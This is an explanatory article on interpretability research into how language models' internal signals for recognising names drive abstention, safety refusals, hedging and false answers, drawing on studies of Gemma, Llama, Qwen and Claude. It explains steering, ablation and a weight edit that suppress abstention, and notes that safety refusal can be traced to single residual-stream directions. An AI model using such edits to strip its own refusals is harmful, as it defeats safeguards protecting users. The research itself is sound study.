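# How internal recognition of known entities shapes refusals and hedging in language models

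## Ways a model declines, and how researchers look inside it

A large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, produces text piece by piece from patterns it learned in training. Instead of answering a question, it sometimes replies that no information is available, declines to help, or writes a fluent paragraph that commits to nothing. When the question concerns a named person, the outcome depends partly on whether the model recognises the name. Researchers have found signals inside several models that track this recognition, and they can change the reply by changing the signals. No published experiment seems to have tested directly whether the same signals make a model more guarded when it judges a famous person than when it judges an obscure one.

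Take the basketball player LeBron James, a second player nobody has heard of, and four prompts:

1. When was the player LeBron James born?
2. When was the player Wilson Brown born?
3. How can I find LeBron James's private phone number?
4. Is LeBron James evil?

The names in the first two prompts come from *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). Wilson Brown does not exist, and the chat version of Gemma 2, a small open model from Google, declined to answer a question about him. This is knowledge abstention, a reply that contains no substantive answer and gives missing knowledge as the reason. If the model had given a birth date, that would have been a false answer, which most people call a hallucination. The model can also answer the first prompt falsely, by giving the wrong date for James.

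The third prompt adapts a template from *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026). A model that declines it will probably cite privacy. This is a safety refusal, in which a model declines because the request counts as harmful, unethical or against policy. A model can refuse for safety reasons even when it is capable of complying (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*).

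The fourth prompt is harder to interpret because it can produce several kinds of response. A typical reply might mention James's charity work and some criticism of him, then say that "evil" is a strong word and that people differ. This is hedging, in which the model answers but withholds or softens its commitment. The model could also flatly refuse to judge individuals or, if the prompt names Wilson Brown, say that no such person is on record. A difference between famous and unknown names on this prompt could therefore reflect a difference in moral caution, or just knowledge abstention that occurs for one group of names and not the other.

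*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) also covers declining to answer ambiguous questions, such as when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without specifying which version.

### Scoring the replies

The simplest way to detect refusals is string matching. The experimenter lists phrases that typically appear in refusals, and a program searches each reply for them. Ferrando and colleagues, for example, looked for wordings like "Unfortunately, I don't have access to real-time information". In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) had three people label replies to 450 prompts, some unsafe and some harmless but similar-looking. String matching gave the same label as the humans on 90.0% of the 401 replies where all three agreed. WildGuard, a model that classifies replies as refusals or not, did so on 96.3%.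 Pairs of human labellers agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of replies. Typical disagreements involved replies that asked for clarification, or that stated a limitation and then helped a bit anyway.

String matching is less reliable when it finds no refusal phrase. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* that the absence of such a phrase is poor evidence that the model did what the prompt asked. String matching also needs a new list of phrases for every language. For *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) wrote lists for 16 languages and checked each hit by hand, which left 790 refusals in about 74,000 passages.

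The common alternative is to have a second language model judge the reply. The benchmark *AbstentionBench* (2025) has a widely reused prompt for this, which *AbstentionOPSD* (2026) reprints. The prompt gives the judge the question, any reference answers, the reply, and a label saying whether the model ought to abstain, and it requires a one-word verdict on whether the reply abstains. Including the label could pull the verdict toward it. Measured against human annotations, Llama 3.3 70B, one of the judges in *AbstentionBench*, was right about 94% of the replies it flagged as abstentions (a precision of 0.94) but missed a quarter of all abstentions (a recall of 0.75).

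A single yes-or-no label for refusal also fits some replies badly, because they both decline and answer. For example, a model might write that it has no record of Wilson Brown but that he was born in 1974. Lim and colleagues found enough of these mixed replies that they had their judge give two separate verdicts, one on whether the model abstained and one on whether it attempted an answer.

A score for declining doesn't separate false answers from correct ones, so detecting false answers requires a further check. In *XSTest* (2023), the source of Joad and colleagues' 450 prompts, human labellers sorted replies into full compliance, partial refusal and full refusal. They agreed on 94% to 98% of replies, depending on the model, but they counted any direct attempt to answer as compliance, even if it was inaccurate. *AbstentionBench* uses a second judge to compare replies with reference answers,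 but only for questions that have an answer. A question about an invented athlete's birth date needs no reference answer, because any date is wrong.

Hedging is the hardest to score. One approach is to count hedge words, as *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) did. It found the most hedging in a reasoning model called QwQ-32B, at 3.91 hedges and similar markers per hundred words. But the same model also most often settled on its verdict early, before weighing the considerations, so a model can use words like "perhaps" often without being undecided. A rubric can better capture how much a reply hedges in content. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses a model to rate replies from 1, a clear argument with no caveats, to 5, a reply with so many competing perspectives that its position is hard to find.

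Researchers also disagree about where hedging ends and refusal begins. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) scores them separately. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its replies and refused in 5%. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, counts a reply that takes no position as a refusal. Under that rule, the typical reply to "Is LeBron James evil?" counts as a refusal instead of a hedge, even though the model hasn't changed.

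Score levels also vary between judge models. When Anthropic replaced its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, with OpenAI's GPT-5, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.82 for refusals and 0.76 for opposing views, across only six models. In the study by Amayuelas and colleagues, the share of reply pairs rated politically even-handed ranged from 85.9% to 97.2% across three judges from different developers, but the judges' ratings matched on which topics were worst and which side the models favoured. Differences between conditions scored by the same judge are probably more reliable than any absolute rate.

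### The residual stream, and directions in it

All of this concerns the text that comes out. To look inside, researchers mostly study the residual stream. A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and for each token position it keeps a running list of numbers. Every layer reads the list and adds something to it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write the update roughly as

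new x = x + attention(x) + feed-forward(x + attention(x)),

where x is the list, the attention part brings in information from earlier positions, and the feed-forward part works on one position at a time. Qwen3-4B, the model Itai and colleagues mainly used, has 36 layers and 2,560 numbers per position.

A list of 2,560 numbers is also an arrow in a space of 2,560 dimensions. A good deal of evidence suggests models represent many properties of the input as directions in this space, so moving further along a direction means more of the corresponding property. The simplest way to find such a direction is difference in means. Researchers collect prompts with the property and prompts without it, average the residual stream over each set, and subtract the second average from the first.

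Suppose, in a two-dimensional example, that prompts with unfamiliar names average (4, 0) and prompts with familiar names average (1, 4). The difference is (3, −4), which has length 5, so the direction scaled to length 1 is d = (0.6, −0.8). Multiplying a prompt's entries by the matching entries of d and adding the results gives the prompt's position along d. The unfamiliar average is at 2.4 and the familiar average is at −2.6.

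Now take one prompt about a famous player, at x = (2, 3). It sits at −1.2, on the familiar side. Steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x becomes x + αd.

Setting α = 5 moves the prompt to (5, −1), which is 3.8 along d. The later layers then process this altered state, and the experimenter checks whether the reply changes. But 3.8 is well above 2.4, the average for unfamiliar names. Steering can easily push a model into states that ordinary text rarely produces, and a changed reply then shows that the direction can affect behaviour, but not that it normally does.

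Ablation removes the direction instead. For a d of length 1,

x becomes x − (x·d)d,

where x·d is the position along d. The prompt at (2, 3) moves to (2.72, 2.04), which sits at exactly 0, and everything at right angles to d stays as it was. If behaviour changes, the model was presumably using something along that direction. In the toy example 0 happens to fall between the two averages. In a real model it needn't, and for that reason some experimenters set a component to its average value and not to zero.

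Researchers have to choose the strength α, which has no natural unit. Lim and colleagues set it as a fraction of the typical length of the residual stream, choosing 0.65 for a Llama model and 0.05 for a Gemma model. If α is too large, the text degenerates into repetition.

A direction computed by difference in means also captures anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts, which is a serious problem for names. If the familiar names are all athletes and the unfamiliar ones all novelists, the direction partly reflects profession. Itai and colleagues addressed this by building pairs of prompts from one template, such as "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" and the same question about an invented novel, *Starlight Reverie*. Directions from 64 such pairs changed behaviour more than directions from prompts gathered from unrelated datasets.

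### Latents and the sparse autoencoder

With difference in means, the researcher has to decide beforehand which property to look for. A sparse autoencoder goes the other way and finds a large stock of directions without labels. It is a small separate network that rewrites the residual stream as a sum of a few pieces:

x ≈ a(x)W + b.

Each row of the table W is a direction, b is a constant offset, and a(x) lists how much of each row to use. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and penalises using many rows at once, so nearly all entries of a(x) are zero for any given input. A latent is a row together with its entry in a(x), and it is active when that entry is above zero.

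In the two-dimensional toy example, let W have three rows, (1, 0) for sport, (0, 1) for film and (0.6, −0.8) for an unfamiliar name, and let b be zero. A prompt at (4, −4) then comes out as a(x) = (1, 0, 5), meaning a little sport, no film and a lot of unfamiliar name. There are deliberately more latents than dimensions, because models seem to represent more properties than they have dimensions by using directions that are nearly at right angles. Zhang and colleagues say the usual range is 16 to 128 times as many latents as dimensions.

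A person, or often another language model, assigns labels such as "sport" and "film" by reading the passages on which a latent is most active and summarizing them. Not every latent has an obvious meaning. The "≈" in the formula means that the latents only approximate the model's activity. Yeo and colleagues write the formula with an explicit error term, which contains whatever the latents leave out, though the model may still use that information.

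Raising one latent's entry by α is the same as adding α times its row of W to the residual stream, so the steering formula x + αd covers this case. An experimenter can also ablate a latent by setting its entry to zero and rebuilding x from the rest. Ferrando and colleagues used these methods to find latents that are active mostly on familiar names or mostly on unfamiliar ones.

### How alike are two directions?

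The usual measure of how closely two directions align is the cosine of the angle between them, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries divided by the product of their lengths. The cosine is 1 for directions that point the same way, 0 for directions at right angles, and −1 for opposite directions. A cosine of 0.75 corresponds to an angle of about 41 degrees, and 0.19 to about 79 degrees, which is close to a right angle. The square of the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which is 56% at 0.75 and under 4% at 0.19. Son and colleagues report cosines of 0.70 to 0.79 between two refusal directions, at the layer where each model's pair was most alike.

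In high dimensions, though, a cosine of 0.19 is larger than chance would give. The cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of around one over the square root of the number of dimensions. For the 2,560 dimensions of Qwen3-4B that is about 0.02, nearly ten times smaller than 0.19. But this rule assumes that directions are spread evenly in space, and the vectors in a residual stream are not. Son and colleagues found average cosines of 0.92 to 0.99 between the raw vectors of two sets of harmless prompts. Most of what a vector contains at a given layer is common to all prompts, and subtracting one average from another removes much of it.

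Two directions with a small cosine similarity don't necessarily work independently. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper, showed that changing one direction can alter the effect of another at right angles to it, because the model's later layers are nonlinear.

Much of this toolkit became standard for studying refusals after Arditi and colleagues published *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They found that safety refusal in 13 open chat models, with up to 72 billion parameters, depended largely on one direction in the residual stream. Later, *The Geometry of Refusal* identified multiple independent directions. Joad and colleagues computed a direction for each of eleven sets of prompts and found that the typical cosine similarity between them was only 0.4 to 0.6. By then, Ferrando and colleagues had extended the idea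 from harmful requests to unfamiliar names.

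## The internal signals that mark a name as known or unknown

Ferrando and colleagues posted their study in November 2024 and published it at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They wanted to find out whether a model has a general signal for names it can recall facts about, separate from the facts themselves. This required many names that a particular model could recall facts about and many that it couldn't.

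### Finding the latents

They took the names from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia: 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs. They also collected several facts about each, such as a player's birthplace, birth date and teams, or a song's artist, album, year and genre. The model then completed sentences like "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and a program compared each completion with Wikidata, allowing small differences in spelling.

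Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between. The label depends on the model as well as the name, so a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B may be known to a larger model. Some labels are surely wrong. A model can guess a film's genre, or a city's country from the sound of its name, and it can get the listed facts wrong despite having learned many others. These errors were acceptable because the study only needed the two groups to differ clearly on average.

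The measurements come from the residual stream at the last token of each name. Models read from left to right, so this is the first position where the whole name is available, and earlier research had found that models gather information about a name there. Ferrando and colleagues passed these vectors through Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for every layer of the Gemma 2 models. For each latent they then computed a separation score:

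score = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active.

A score of 1 would mean that the latent is active on every known name and on no unknown one. A latent that is active equally often on both scores 0. The score for unknown-entity latents swaps the share of known names and the share of unknown names on which the latent is active.

A latent that works only for players could be responding to something about basketball. Ferrando and colleagues therefore scored each latent separately in the four categories, and ranked it by its worst one. Here is how that plays out for two latents with invented firing rates:

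| | Players | Films | Cities | Songs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A, active on known names | 92% | 85% | 80% | 30% |
| Latent A, active on unknown names | 4% | 5% | 10% | 22% |
| **Latent A, score** | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
| Latent B, active on known names | 60% | 58% | 65% | 55% |
| Latent B, active on unknown names | 8% | 10% | 12% | 10% |
| **Latent B, score** | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 0.45 |

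Latent A has the higher average score, 0.62 against 0.50, but the rule picks latent B because its lowest score is 0.45, while latent A's is 0.08, for songs. Ferrando and colleagues also excluded any latent that was active on more than 2% of random tokens from ordinary text, since a signal about names should be inactive most of the time.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off. The latents that worked across all four categories were also in the middle layers. The best were a known-entity latent in layer 13 and an unknown-entity latent in layer 15. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) later audited these two latents to see whether the model relies on them.

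The known-entity latent activates on "Michael Jordan", "12 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", while the unknown-entity latent activates on the altered versions "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues also tested both latents on sentences about companies, landmarks and scientists, and on fantasy names like the Zanthar civilization, and concluded that the latents are highly general.

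Songs released after the models' training data ended in August 2024 provide a further test, since they should all be unknown. On 283 such titles, Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity latent was active 53% of the time and its known-entity latent 6%. The figures were 55% and 22% for Gemma 2 9B, and 76% and 13% for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. As expected, the unknown-entity latent was active more often in all three models, but the separation was far from perfect. In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41% of the titles activated neither latent, so the two latents don't classify every title as known or unknown. New songs often share titles with old songs or everyday phrases, which may explain some of the errors.

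The latents may instead register how predictable a token is, since famous names are easier to predict. "Men", for example, is easy to guess after "12 Angry". Ferrando and colleagues tested this on web text and found almost no correlation between predictability and activity in Gemma 2 2B (0.067 for the known-entity latent and 0.000 for the unknown-entity latent). However, the known-entity latent was active on only 0.6% of tokens, too few to produce a large correlation. If the latent were simply on or off, 0.067 would mean that the tokens where it was on were nearly 0.9 standard deviations more predictable than the rest. Predictability may well account for part of that latent's behaviour. The zero for the unknown-entity latent is better evidence against this explanation, although the tokens where it was active were also somewhat less predictable than average.

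### Changing the reply

The findings so far concern Gemma's base model, which only continues text. Google trained the chat model further on conversations, including examples that teach it to decline when it lacks the knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues used the base model's latents to steer the chat model on 100 questions about unknown names. They added a latent's direction at the last token of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. At the strengths they used, between 400 and 550, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream at those layers, which holds everything the model had computed at that position.

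Steering with the unknown-entity latent made Gemma 2 2B abstain on almost every question in all four categories. When asked where LeBron James was born, the model normally answers Akron, Ohio, but under this steering it replied that it couldn't provide personal details like birthplaces. Steering with the known-entity latent reduced abstention only slightly on average, though it did make the model answer the question about the invented player Wilson Brown, describing him as a professional baseball player born on August 1, 1994.

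Steering strength matters a lot, as replies about the basketball player Leo Barnhorst show. With no steering, the chat model gave his birthplace as Berlin. At a strength of 200, its reply was that it had no access to such information, and at 400, that it couldn't find a player of that name. At 500, which is within the range Ferrando and colleagues used, it described him as a professional soccer player. At 700, it output a request for the correct spelling, and by 1,200 its reply began with a word fragment.

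Ferrando and colleagues also edited the model's weights. Every layer writes to the residual stream through matrices, and they changed each one so that it could no longer write anything along the unknown-entity direction d:

W becomes W − (Wdᵀ)d.

This edit makes the ablation from the toy example a permanent part of the model. Abstention on unknown names fell sharply. In one way, the edit is better evidence than steering, because it doesn't push the model into an extreme state. But it removes everything that any layer writes along the ablated direction, including anything unrelated to unfamiliar names.

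To test whether any push of that size would change the replies, Ferrando and colleagues steered with ten random latents at the same layer and strength. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, ran a similar control on a newer model, Gemma 4 12B, using a difference-in-means direction between well-known athletes and a mix of obscure and invented ones. Steering towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals on well-known Polish athletes from 24% to 100%, and steering towards "familiar" lowered them on the obscure and invented ones from 73% to 0%. Random directions of the same length never produced a refusal, but this result is not decisive because, at the strengths where the real direction had its full effect, they reduced every reply to text too broken to express a refusal.

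Ferrando and colleagues found that the latents work partly through attention heads, the components that copy information from earlier positions to later ones. Some heads in Gemma 2 2B copy facts about a name to the position where the answer starts. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, one of them copies "Clippers" and "Raptors", two of his teams. These heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Steering with the unknown-entity latent weakened their attention even when the name was known, and steering with the known-entity latent strengthened it. So besides prompting a refusal, the unknown-entity latent also seems to suppress the copying of facts about the name. Anthropic has since traced a related circuit in Claude.

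These attention tests used a strength of only 100 in the Gemma models and had clearer controls. In Gemma 2 2B, the known-entity latent raised attention significantly more than each of ten random latents did, and the unknown-entity latent lowered it significantly more than nine of the ten. In Gemma 2 9B, the known-entity latent again had a significantly larger effect than all ten, but the top-ranked unknown-entity latent had a significantly larger effect than only one. The second-ranked latent had a significantly larger effect than nine, so the selection method may not pick the latent with the most influence.

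The effects on abstention were also weaker in the larger models. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with the unknown-entity latent increased abstention and the weight edit reduced it, but steering with the known-entity latent did not reduce it. That model already abstained on most unknown names, so Ferrando and colleagues had to add questions about known names to see an increase. Still, the base-model latents did affect the chat models, even though the sparse autoencoders learned from text that the base model read, before any training on when to decline. Ferrando and colleagues infer that chat training repurposed an existing signal, which seems plausible because it is probably easier to connect an existing signal to a reply than to create a new one.

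### Recognition and what it resembles

Recognition is a model's internal signal that it can recall facts about a named entity. It is easy to confuse with several things that usually accompany it, and the differences matter for any experiment that compares famous people with obscure ones.

A model can recognize a name without knowing the particular fact in question. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, measured both recognition and factual knowledge in Bielik, a family of Polish models, by asking who 42 famous, 42 obscure and 42 invented athletes were. A probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity, told the famous from the invented almost perfectly at every model size. Its AUROC, the chance that a random famous name scores higher than a random invented one, was at least 0.99. But the smallest model described none of the 42 famous athletes correctly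 in all five attempts, and the largest did so for only 19. A typical mistake was to credit the footballer Robert Lewandowski with a world championship he never won. A more lenient judge, which forgave omissions and cut-off replies, raised the counts to 6 and 33, so the low counts are partly an artefact of strict grading. Even under the lenient judge, the smallest model failed on most of the famous athletes.

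Ferrando and colleagues searched separately for latents that predict wrong answers. They used an older chat model, Gemma 2B, and looked at the token just before the reply, excluding questions the model declined. The best latent separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73. It was also active on news sentences about facts not yet disclosed or determined, such as the cause of a fire, so it seems to track uncertainty in general.

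Recognition also doesn't establish whether something exists. In the Bielik models, famous athletes were about as easy to separate from obscure real ones as from invented ones. Before any steering, Gemma 4 12B declined to describe 81% of the obscure real athletes and 64% of the invented ones. With 42 names in each group, the gap could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the model can detect invented names. Conversely, Brzezinka points out that a model can register that something exists but have no usable facts about it.

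"Wilson" and "Brown" are both common names, yet together they activate the unknown-entity latent, so familiar parts aren't enough to make a full name count as known. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco, 2026) could measure how often full names appeared in training because it studied Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Depending on the category, the median real name appeared between 112 and 1,989 times in that data, and the median artificial replacement between zero and two times. In models with more than two billion parameters, probes at the last token of the name distinguished real names from artificial ones with an AUROC above 0.9. This shows that the models register exposure to a name, but not necessarily that they can recall facts about the entity, since a person's name can appear hundreds of times in author lists without any other information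 about them.

Probes may also detect how a name is spelled. Brzezinka trained a classifier only on the letters of Polish names, and it separated real names from invented ones with an AUROC of up to 0.79. Probes on four models' internal activity reached 0.86 to 0.93. That activity therefore contains information beyond spelling, but much of the apparent recognition could come from slightly unusual spellings in the invented names.

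The difference between recognition and fame is probably the most important one for moral judgments about prominent people. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, companies, tools and other entities. They scored each entity by the share of models that stated a specific, correct fact that the question didn't give away. The score therefore measures recognition through models' replies rather than their internal signals. Nobel laureates scored above 0.95, but gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad averaged 0.12, compared with 0.40 for ordinary working researchers. Johnny Ho, a three-time gold medallist in informatics who co-founded the AI company Perplexity, scored 0.28, while the company scored 0.89. A US visa appointment tracker with a peak audience of nearly a million people scored only 0.39. Li and Shi argue that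 models learn a name from texts that connect it to a distinctive piece of work, and that a large audience or a prestigious medal doesn't guarantee such texts.

More famous names don't always produce a stronger internal signal of recognition. Brzezinka compared probe scores for 1,200 real Polish people and cities with their Wikipedia page views. The rank correlation was 0.57 in the largest Bielik model but only 0.09 in Gemma 4 12B and 0.11 in Qwen3-14B, although probes on the latter two models still separated real names from invented ones. Further training on Polish text strengthened the correlation in two other models. Page views can therefore be a poor proxy for whether a given model recognizes a name, so experimenters should measure recognition directly.

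Asking a model whether it knows a name isn't a good way to find out. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B "Are you sure you know" a given player or film, it leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering with the recognition latents moved the answer in the expected direction, but only slightly for unknown names. Li and Shi had models say which of two names they recognised better. Each model's ranking had a correlation of about 0.6 with how widely the whole panel of models knew the names, but almost no relation to what that model itself had been able to recall.

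A model can also recognise that a name is unfamiliar and answer anyway. The Bielik models produced two refusals and one hedge in 2,520 replies about athletes, a third of whom didn't exist. Srinivas and colleagues found that the Pythia models strongly favoured specific completions over vaguer, safer ones, whether or not the name was real. Gemma 4 12B does abstain, but much more often on real people (52% to 64% of the time, depending on their profession) than on cities (3%). Brzezinka interprets this as special caution about biographies. Caution may not explain the whole gap, because a city question is also easier to answer safely, since "a town in Poland" is true of every city on the list.

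### A namesake, a misspelling and an obscure player

Suppose a user asks about a dentist called Michael Jordan. The model can recall facts about the name but not about the dentist. This counts as recognition under the definition above, which is about names. That seems right as a description of the signal, but the reply can still contain facts about the wrong person. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) used 500 ambiguous names from Wikipedia, each shared by 4.6 entries on average, and showed that models write biographies that combine true claims about different people. Li and Shi avoid the problem by adding a role and field to each name, and they count a biography of the wrong person as a failure to recognise the right one.

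Context can help a model tell namesakes apart. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied how well internal vectors separate different things with the same name. In Llama 2 7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state were mixed together at the start but clearly separate by layer 8. The researchers gave the model each sentence twice and measured the second mention, so the whole sentence was available as context. Ferrando and colleagues measured the first mention, where only the preceding words can affect the signal. "The dentist Michael Jordan" might therefore produce a different signal from "Michael Jordan, a dentist", though Ferrando and colleagues didn't test this.

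The misspelt name "Michael Joordan" activates the unknown-entity latent, but that doesn't settle whether the model can still recall facts about Jordan from it. Other models sometimes can. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for single neurons that respond to one particular entity. The neuron they found for Barack Obama also ranked first for most misspellings of his name. When they reversed its activity, the model's recall of facts about Obama dropped to about 12% of normal, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. Because such a neuron identifies one person and Ferrando and colleagues' latents register familiarity in general, a model could in principle identify "Joordan" as Jordan while its unknown-entity latent is active.

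*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models recalled facts about the same thing under different names. Changes in accents or punctuation usually made little difference, aliases and abbreviations made the most difference, and common errors were generally in between. One model, Pythia-12B, correctly answered that Stan Coveleski was a baseball player but called "Stan Covaleski" an actor. Whether a misspelt name counts as recognised therefore depends on the model and the error, and can be found out only by asking for the facts using that spelling.

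Leo Barnhorst, whose birthplace the model gave as Berlin, is an obscure but real person with a Wikidata entry. Gemma 2 2B got all the listed facts about him wrong, so by definition it doesn't recognise him, though a larger model might. He is easy to classify because he is at one extreme. Many real people, such as a provincial mayor for whom a model can name only the party, would fall in the group with exactly one correct fact. Ferrando and colleagues discarded that group, so their scores don't show how the latents behave on people a model half knows.

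## How recognising a name lets an answer through, and how false answers arise

When a model recognises a person's name but knows little else about them, it may start to answer without having the fact asked for. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced a case like this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They found evidence that the model declines factual questions by default, and that recognising a name switches this default off.

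Lindsey and colleagues worked with a modified copy of the model, in which a transcoder replaces the feed-forward parts. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it imitates a layer's computation instead of reconstructing the layer's output. This one had 30 million features, which correspond to an autoencoder's latents. For a single prompt, they calculated how much each active feature raised or lowered later features and how much it contributed to the next token. They call the result an attribution graph. They kept only its strongest links and grouped features with related meanings by hand. Because the graph describes the copy, they then tested its predictions by changing features in the original model.

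### From Michael Batkin to Michael Jordan

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using an invented name and leaving out the formatting that marks a conversation between a user and an assistant. The model continued with "Pickleball", a reasonable guess because the sentence almost has to end in a sport. When a user asked which sport Batkin plays and wanted a one-word answer, the model instead apologised and said it could find no definitive record of him.

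The graph for the first token of that apology contained two competing paths. On one path, features related to sport activated features that make the model name a sport. On the other, a group of "can't answer" features promoted the apology, and this path was stronger. The "can't answer" features are typically active when the assistant questions a user's premise or states that it lacks information. On the Batkin prompt they had two sources of input:

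- features that are active in conversations with the assistant generally, whatever the topic;
- "unknown name" features, which respond to the separate tokens of the name and to a general feature for first names.

The conversation format seems enough to activate "can't answer", and any name seems to activate "unknown name" unless something prevents it. The model therefore starts out inclined to decline, even without evidence that Batkin is obscure.

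Recognition removes that inclination. When the user asks about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate two more general groups of features, "known entity" and "known answer". These two groups inhibit the "can't answer" features, which are weak or inactive on this prompt, and the model answers "Basketball". The known-entity latent that Ferrando and colleagues found in Gemma is probably closely related to these two groups.

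A toy version with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Let K be the strength of the recognition features. The "unknown name" features have strength

U = max(0, 3 − K),

and the "can't answer" features have strength

C = max(0, 2 + U − K),

where 2 is the input from the conversation format. Suppose the push towards a concrete answer has strength 3, so the model declines whenever C is greater than 3. For Batkin, K is 0, which gives U = 3 and C = 5, and the model declines. For Jordan, let K be 5. Then U and C are both 0, and the model answers.

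If this circuit is right, changing K alone should reverse each outcome. Lindsey and colleagues turned up the recognition features on the Batkin prompt, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in some cases chess. So these features can let an answer through without supplying a fact to support it. On the Jordan prompt they turned down the "known answer" features, and the model sometimes gave replies that resemble a refusal, such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

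In another intervention, turning up the "unknown name" features on the Jordan prompt did not make the model decline. The toy version happens to reproduce this. If U is forced up to 3 while K stays at 5, C is still 0, because recognition also inhibits "can't answer" directly. The same direct inhibition may explain the model's behaviour, but Lindsey and colleagues did not expect the result and infer that they have found only part of the mechanism.

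### A paper that Andrej Karpathy did not write

Andrej Karpathy is a well-known AI researcher who has published many papers. When asked to name one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper by other people. The guess is plausible because Karpathy works on the same kind of neural network. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to know why the model guessed at all.

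For comparison, Lindsey and colleagues asked the same question about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. The model apologised, said Batson might be a researcher, and did not name a paper. The graph looked much like the one for Batkin: "unknown name" features promoted "can't answer", and none of the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt were active. When they turned those features up, the model gave a false answer about Batson too, and stronger interventions had a larger effect.

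Several of the recognition features active on the Jordan prompt were also active on the Karpathy prompt, though more weakly. They inhibited both "unknown name" and "can't answer". When Lindsey and colleagues turned the recognition features down far enough, both groups became more active and the model declined. In the toy version, Karpathy might have K = 2. That gives U = 1 and C = 1, which is too little to outweigh the push of 3 towards an answer. Lowering K to 0.5 gives U = 2.5 and C = 4, and the model declines.

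On this account, the model gives a false answer because its recognition features show only that Karpathy is familiar, while the question requires the title of a paper. Recognition is enough in Jordan's case, since a model that recognises him almost certainly knows his sport. It is a worse guide when the question is about a detail, or when the model recognises the person but knows few facts about them. False answers should therefore be especially common for moderately well-known people. However, Karpathy is a single example, and Lindsey and colleagues didn't test how often the pattern occurs.

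### Limits of the tracing

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases and describe them as existence proofs that a mechanism operates in certain contexts, though it may not operate in others. Even in these cases, they think they have found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

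Some of the gaps come from the method. The copy doesn't reproduce the original model exactly, so each graph includes error nodes, which make up the difference and have no interpretation. The copy also keeps the original model's attention patterns fixed, so a graph can show what information arrives from an earlier position but not why an attention head attended to that position. This matters for names because, in Gemma, the recognition latents work partly by changing how much certain heads attend to a name.

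The interventions also have limits. They had interesting effects only at strengths that were high compared with the features' activity on the original prompts, which suggests that other parts of the model also contribute to the decision. Some agreement between a graph and an intervention is automatic, because the procedure holds features in the earlier layers at their altered values, so Lindsey and colleagues rely most on changes in the model's replies. They also fixed their labels and groupings before measuring the effects, so they couldn't adjust the groups to fit the results.

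### Is abstention the default in other models?

Other groups have rebuilt the tracing tools for small open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3-4B. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and co-authors reviewed this work and reported that it reproduced many of the original findings, although small models often behave less interestingly. They also wrote that a graph records one run and may not reveal the general rule behind it. Error nodes were often so common that they blocked the path the researchers wanted to follow.

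An informal post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, attempted the Jordan and Batkin experiment with these tools. The base model continued "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball" at a probability of 72.8%, while for Batkin its top guess was golf at 12.1%. The author then took the 4,697 features that were active for Jordan but not for Batkin and added them to the Batkin prompt. At twice the features' normal strength, the probability of basketball rose from 3.4% to 12.5%, making it the top guess. At five times, it fell to 1.6% and the predictions no longer made sense.

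This is weak support for the circuit in Claude. Features that are active for Jordan and not for Batkin surely include some about basketball, so adding them may supply the answer itself as well as a signal that the name is familiar. A base model also hasn't been trained to decline questions, so it has no such habit for recognition to switch off. Removing the 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt reduced the probability of "basketball" by about 30 percentage points, but so did removing the same number of random features.

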